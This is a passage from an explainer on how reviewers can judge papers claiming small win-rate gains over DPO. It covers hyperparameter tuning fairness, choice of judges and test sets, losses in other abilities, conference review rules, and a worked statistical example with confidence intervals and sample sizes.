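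A study with 200 human labels is still useful, because it would usually detect an accuracy difference of 16 points, which is enough to create a false gain of 8 points. Such a study answers most of the objection if the paper claims a 10-point gain, but little of it if the paper claims 3 points. With a 3-point claim, the authors can either collect more human labels or claim only that a particular judge prefers their model.

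### Did the authors tune the rival properly?

A trained model depends on its hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate and DPO's β. A new method can beat DPO just because its developers tuned it more carefully. Testing on more prompts can't rule this out, because the badly tuned DPO model really is worse.

We can estimate how many points an uneven search can add. Suppose two methods are equally good, meaning their true scores across possible settings follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The developers try 20 settings for the new method and always identify the best one.

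| Settings tried for the rival | Average lead of the new method |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 points |
| 2 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0 |

Testing on fresh prompts removes the inflation from picking a lucky score, but these leads would remain. A method with more hyperparameters also gets a larger search, even when every hyperparameter is given the same number of values. With three values each, a method with three hyperparameters gets 27 combinations, while a method with two gets 9.

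#### How much the objective matters

Zhang and Ranganath give a further reason to take this objection seriously. They divide training methods by their objective, the quantity that training tries to improve. The objective is a form of win rate in some methods, including RLHF, but not in others, including DPO and fine-tuning on preferred answers. They prove that aiming at the win rate has theoretical advantages that DPO lacks, so we might expect the first group to do better in practice.

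The experiments used Pythia-2.8b, two sets of conversations (OASST and HH), and a judge trained for the purpose on preference data. They varied the choices that determine which model an objective would produce if training worked perfectly. How far training actually reduced the loss predicted the final win rate better than these choices did. Methods that aim at the win rate also did worse in practice than the theory suggests, because their objectives are difficult to optimise.

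A new method's lead over DPO may come from a more successful training run instead of a better objective. Anyone who credits a 3-point gain to a new formula has to rule this out. Reporting both methods' training losses isn't enough, because losses are comparable only between runs with the same objective. Zhang and Ranganath's evidence comes from one small model and two datasets, and the relative importance of the training run and the objective could differ for larger models, but the evidence makes this explanation plausible enough to need an answer.

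Their practical advice covers using several training seeds and choosing checkpoints. Both methods in a comparison need the same treatment. If a paper reports the best of five runs of its own method against a single run of DPO, it creates the same imbalance as in the table.

#### What would answer the objection

Standard checklists already list most of the evidence. The *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* includes the range of hyperparameters considered, the method used to select them, the exact number of training and evaluation runs, and the variation in the results. ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021) adds the selection criterion, the best settings found, and the validation score corresponding to each test score. The validation scores help readers check that the settings were not chosen on the test prompts.

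Publishing DPO's score at every setting tried also helps when the gain is small. If the best β is in the middle of the range and scores drop on both sides of it, a much better value is unlikely to lie just outside the range. If the best β is the smallest one tried, the search stopped too early, and a smaller value might raise DPO's score enough to remove the gain.

No search is exhaustive, so a reviewer can always imagine a better setting. A reviewer who writes only that "DPO may be undertuned" gives the authors nothing to act on. It is more useful to identify the missing run and why the claim depends on it, as in "The search leaves out β = 0.01, which gave the best result in earlier work on this model."

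A comparison can be fair even if the rival method isn't fully tuned. *SimPER* (2025) argues that SimPO, too, needs careful tuning to perform at its best, and proposes a method without hyperparameters because training a large model is usually too expensive to repeat many times. For a developer who can afford only one run, the relevant comparison is one run of each method. A paper can report both kinds of comparison, as long as it doesn't present the single-run one as a comparison with a tuned rival.

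Reviewers may also ask why a paper compares its method with DPO and not with a newer one, but conferences limit such requests. In 2026, NeurIPS generally treats work that appeared online after March 1 as contemporaneous and does not let reviewers reject a paper over a comparison with it. ACL Rolling Review does not require comparisons with work published less than three months before submission.

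### Would the gain appear with another judge or test set?

A single comparison supports a claim about one pair of trained models, one set of prompts and one judge. ACL Rolling Review lists a mismatch between the sample and the claim as a common fault in papers. The claim "Our method improves alignment" needs results from several models and kinds of prompt, while "Our method improves Llama 3 8B's AlpacaEval score, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge" may need only one experiment.

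Authors often answer doubts about a small gain by showing that their method wins in every setting they tried. If two methods are equally good and the settings are independent, the new method will still win all four comparisons one time in sixteen. Four small gains in the same direction are weaker evidence than they look, particularly when all four comparisons use the same prompts and judge. The size of each gain and its confidence interval matter more than the number of wins.

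A second test set is most useful when it differs from the first in a way that could change the result. AlpacaEval's instructions are fairly simple, so a set of difficult coding prompts adds more information than another set of everyday requests. For the same reason, a judge from another developer is a better check than a newer version of the original judge. Requests to test closed commercial models are harder to justify. ACL Rolling Review considers them reasonable only if they bear directly on the paper's claim, and they seldom do when the claim is a small gain for an open model over DPO.

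### Did other abilities get worse?

Training can raise a model's win rate while damaging its other abilities. Jang and colleagues' models, for example, gained on AlpacaEval but lost more than 20 points on school mathematics. If a paper claims that its model is better overall, a reviewer can reasonably ask for tests of those other abilities.

The answer has to include results for the starting model, the new method and a rival such as DPO. Readers need the starting model's results to see whether training caused a loss, and the rival's to see whether that loss is specific to the new method, because DPO may cause the same loss or a larger one.

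"We found no significant drop" is a poor answer when the test is small. On 200 questions, with both models near 60% accuracy and no pairing, the margin on the difference is almost 10 points, so a drop of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. Authors can make a stronger case by stating the largest loss they would accept, then showing that the confidence interval excludes anything worse.

### Is the gain too small to matter?

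Even if the authors have answered every other objection, reviewers may still find a 51% win rate over DPO uninteresting, and more data can only make that figure more precise.

Since February 2025, ACL Rolling Review has asked reviewers to score the soundness of the evidence separately from their excitement about the result, and to justify a low soundness score in the text of the review. A reviewer who believes the 51% win rate but doesn't care about it can lower only the excitement score. The overall recommendation combines both, so the paper may still be rejected, but the authors will know that another experiment on the same question won't help.

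A small gain can be easier to defend if the method has a merit besides its win rate, such as lower training costs. The paper might also explain something, for instance by showing that one simple component produces half of a more complicated method's gain. Under NeurIPS's guidelines, efficiency and insight both count in a paper's favour.

Presenting the tie itself as the discovery is harder. NeurIPS has a separate category for negative results, but it expects them to be surprising, to change how researchers approach an important question, and to offer deeper analysis than a report that an experiment didn't work. A small, inconclusive comparison would not qualify, but a precise one could if many developers had adopted a method for its reported gains and the comparison showed that those gains vanished once DPO was properly tuned.

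### A worked review

Researchers train an 8-billion-parameter model once with DPO and once with a new method. A language-model judge compares the two models' answers to 300 prompts and never declares a tie. The new method wins 159 times and loses 141, and the researchers write in their abstract that it "outperforms DPO" with a win rate of 53%.

A reviewer who sees a 53% win rate on 300 prompts can calculate that the gain may be noise. The standard error is √(0.53 × 0.47 / 300), or 2.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 59%. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. The experiment was also unlikely to detect a gain this small. A significant result on 300 prompts requires a win rate of about 56%, and a model that truly wins 53% of the time would reach that in only about 18% of such experiments.

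Whether the result is good enough depends on the claim.

| Claim about the new method | Does the interval support it? |
|---|---|
| It beats DPO | No, because the interval includes 50% |
| It is no better than DPO | No, because the interval extends to almost 59% |
| It loses to DPO by no more than 3 points | Yes, because the interval stops above 47% |
| It beats DPO by less than 10 points | Yes, because the interval stops below 60% |

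If the new method used half as much memory as DPO, the third claim might be enough for a good paper. But the abstract makes the first claim, so the reviewer has to ask for more evidence or a different abstract.

Detecting a true win rate of 53% with 80% power takes about 2,200 prompts. Both models already exist, so the only extra work is to generate more answers and pay for more verdicts. Drawing several answers to each of the original 300 prompts would be less effective, because it can't reduce the noise from the choice of prompts.

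The reviewer also needs to know how the authors tuned DPO and whether the new method's answers are longer, because 2,200 prompts would measure an unfair comparison just as precisely as a fair one. A useful comment might read:

> You claim an improvement over DPO in the abstract, but 159 wins in 300 comparisons give a 95% interval of 47% to 59%. Please test about 2,200 prompts that you did not use to choose settings, or claim only that the method performs similarly to DPO. Please also list every β and learning rate you tried for each method, and give both models' average answer lengths and a length-controlled win rate. I would raise my soundness score if the gain held up. I would welcome results on a second model, but the claim as written does not depend on them.

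Adding 1,900 new prompts to the original 300 introduces a slight bias, because the extension happens only after a promising start. If the models are equal, the first 300 prompts would raise the expected combined score to 50.4%. Testing on 2,200 new prompts and reporting that result separately avoids the problem.

If the new test gives 53%, the interval is 50.9% to 55.1%, which supports the original claim for these two trained models and this judge. A claim about the training method in general would also need several training runs with each method. If the new test gives 51%, the interval is 48.9% to 53.1%. The authors would then have to drop the word "outperforms", but they could say that any advantage over DPO is probably no more than about 3 points.
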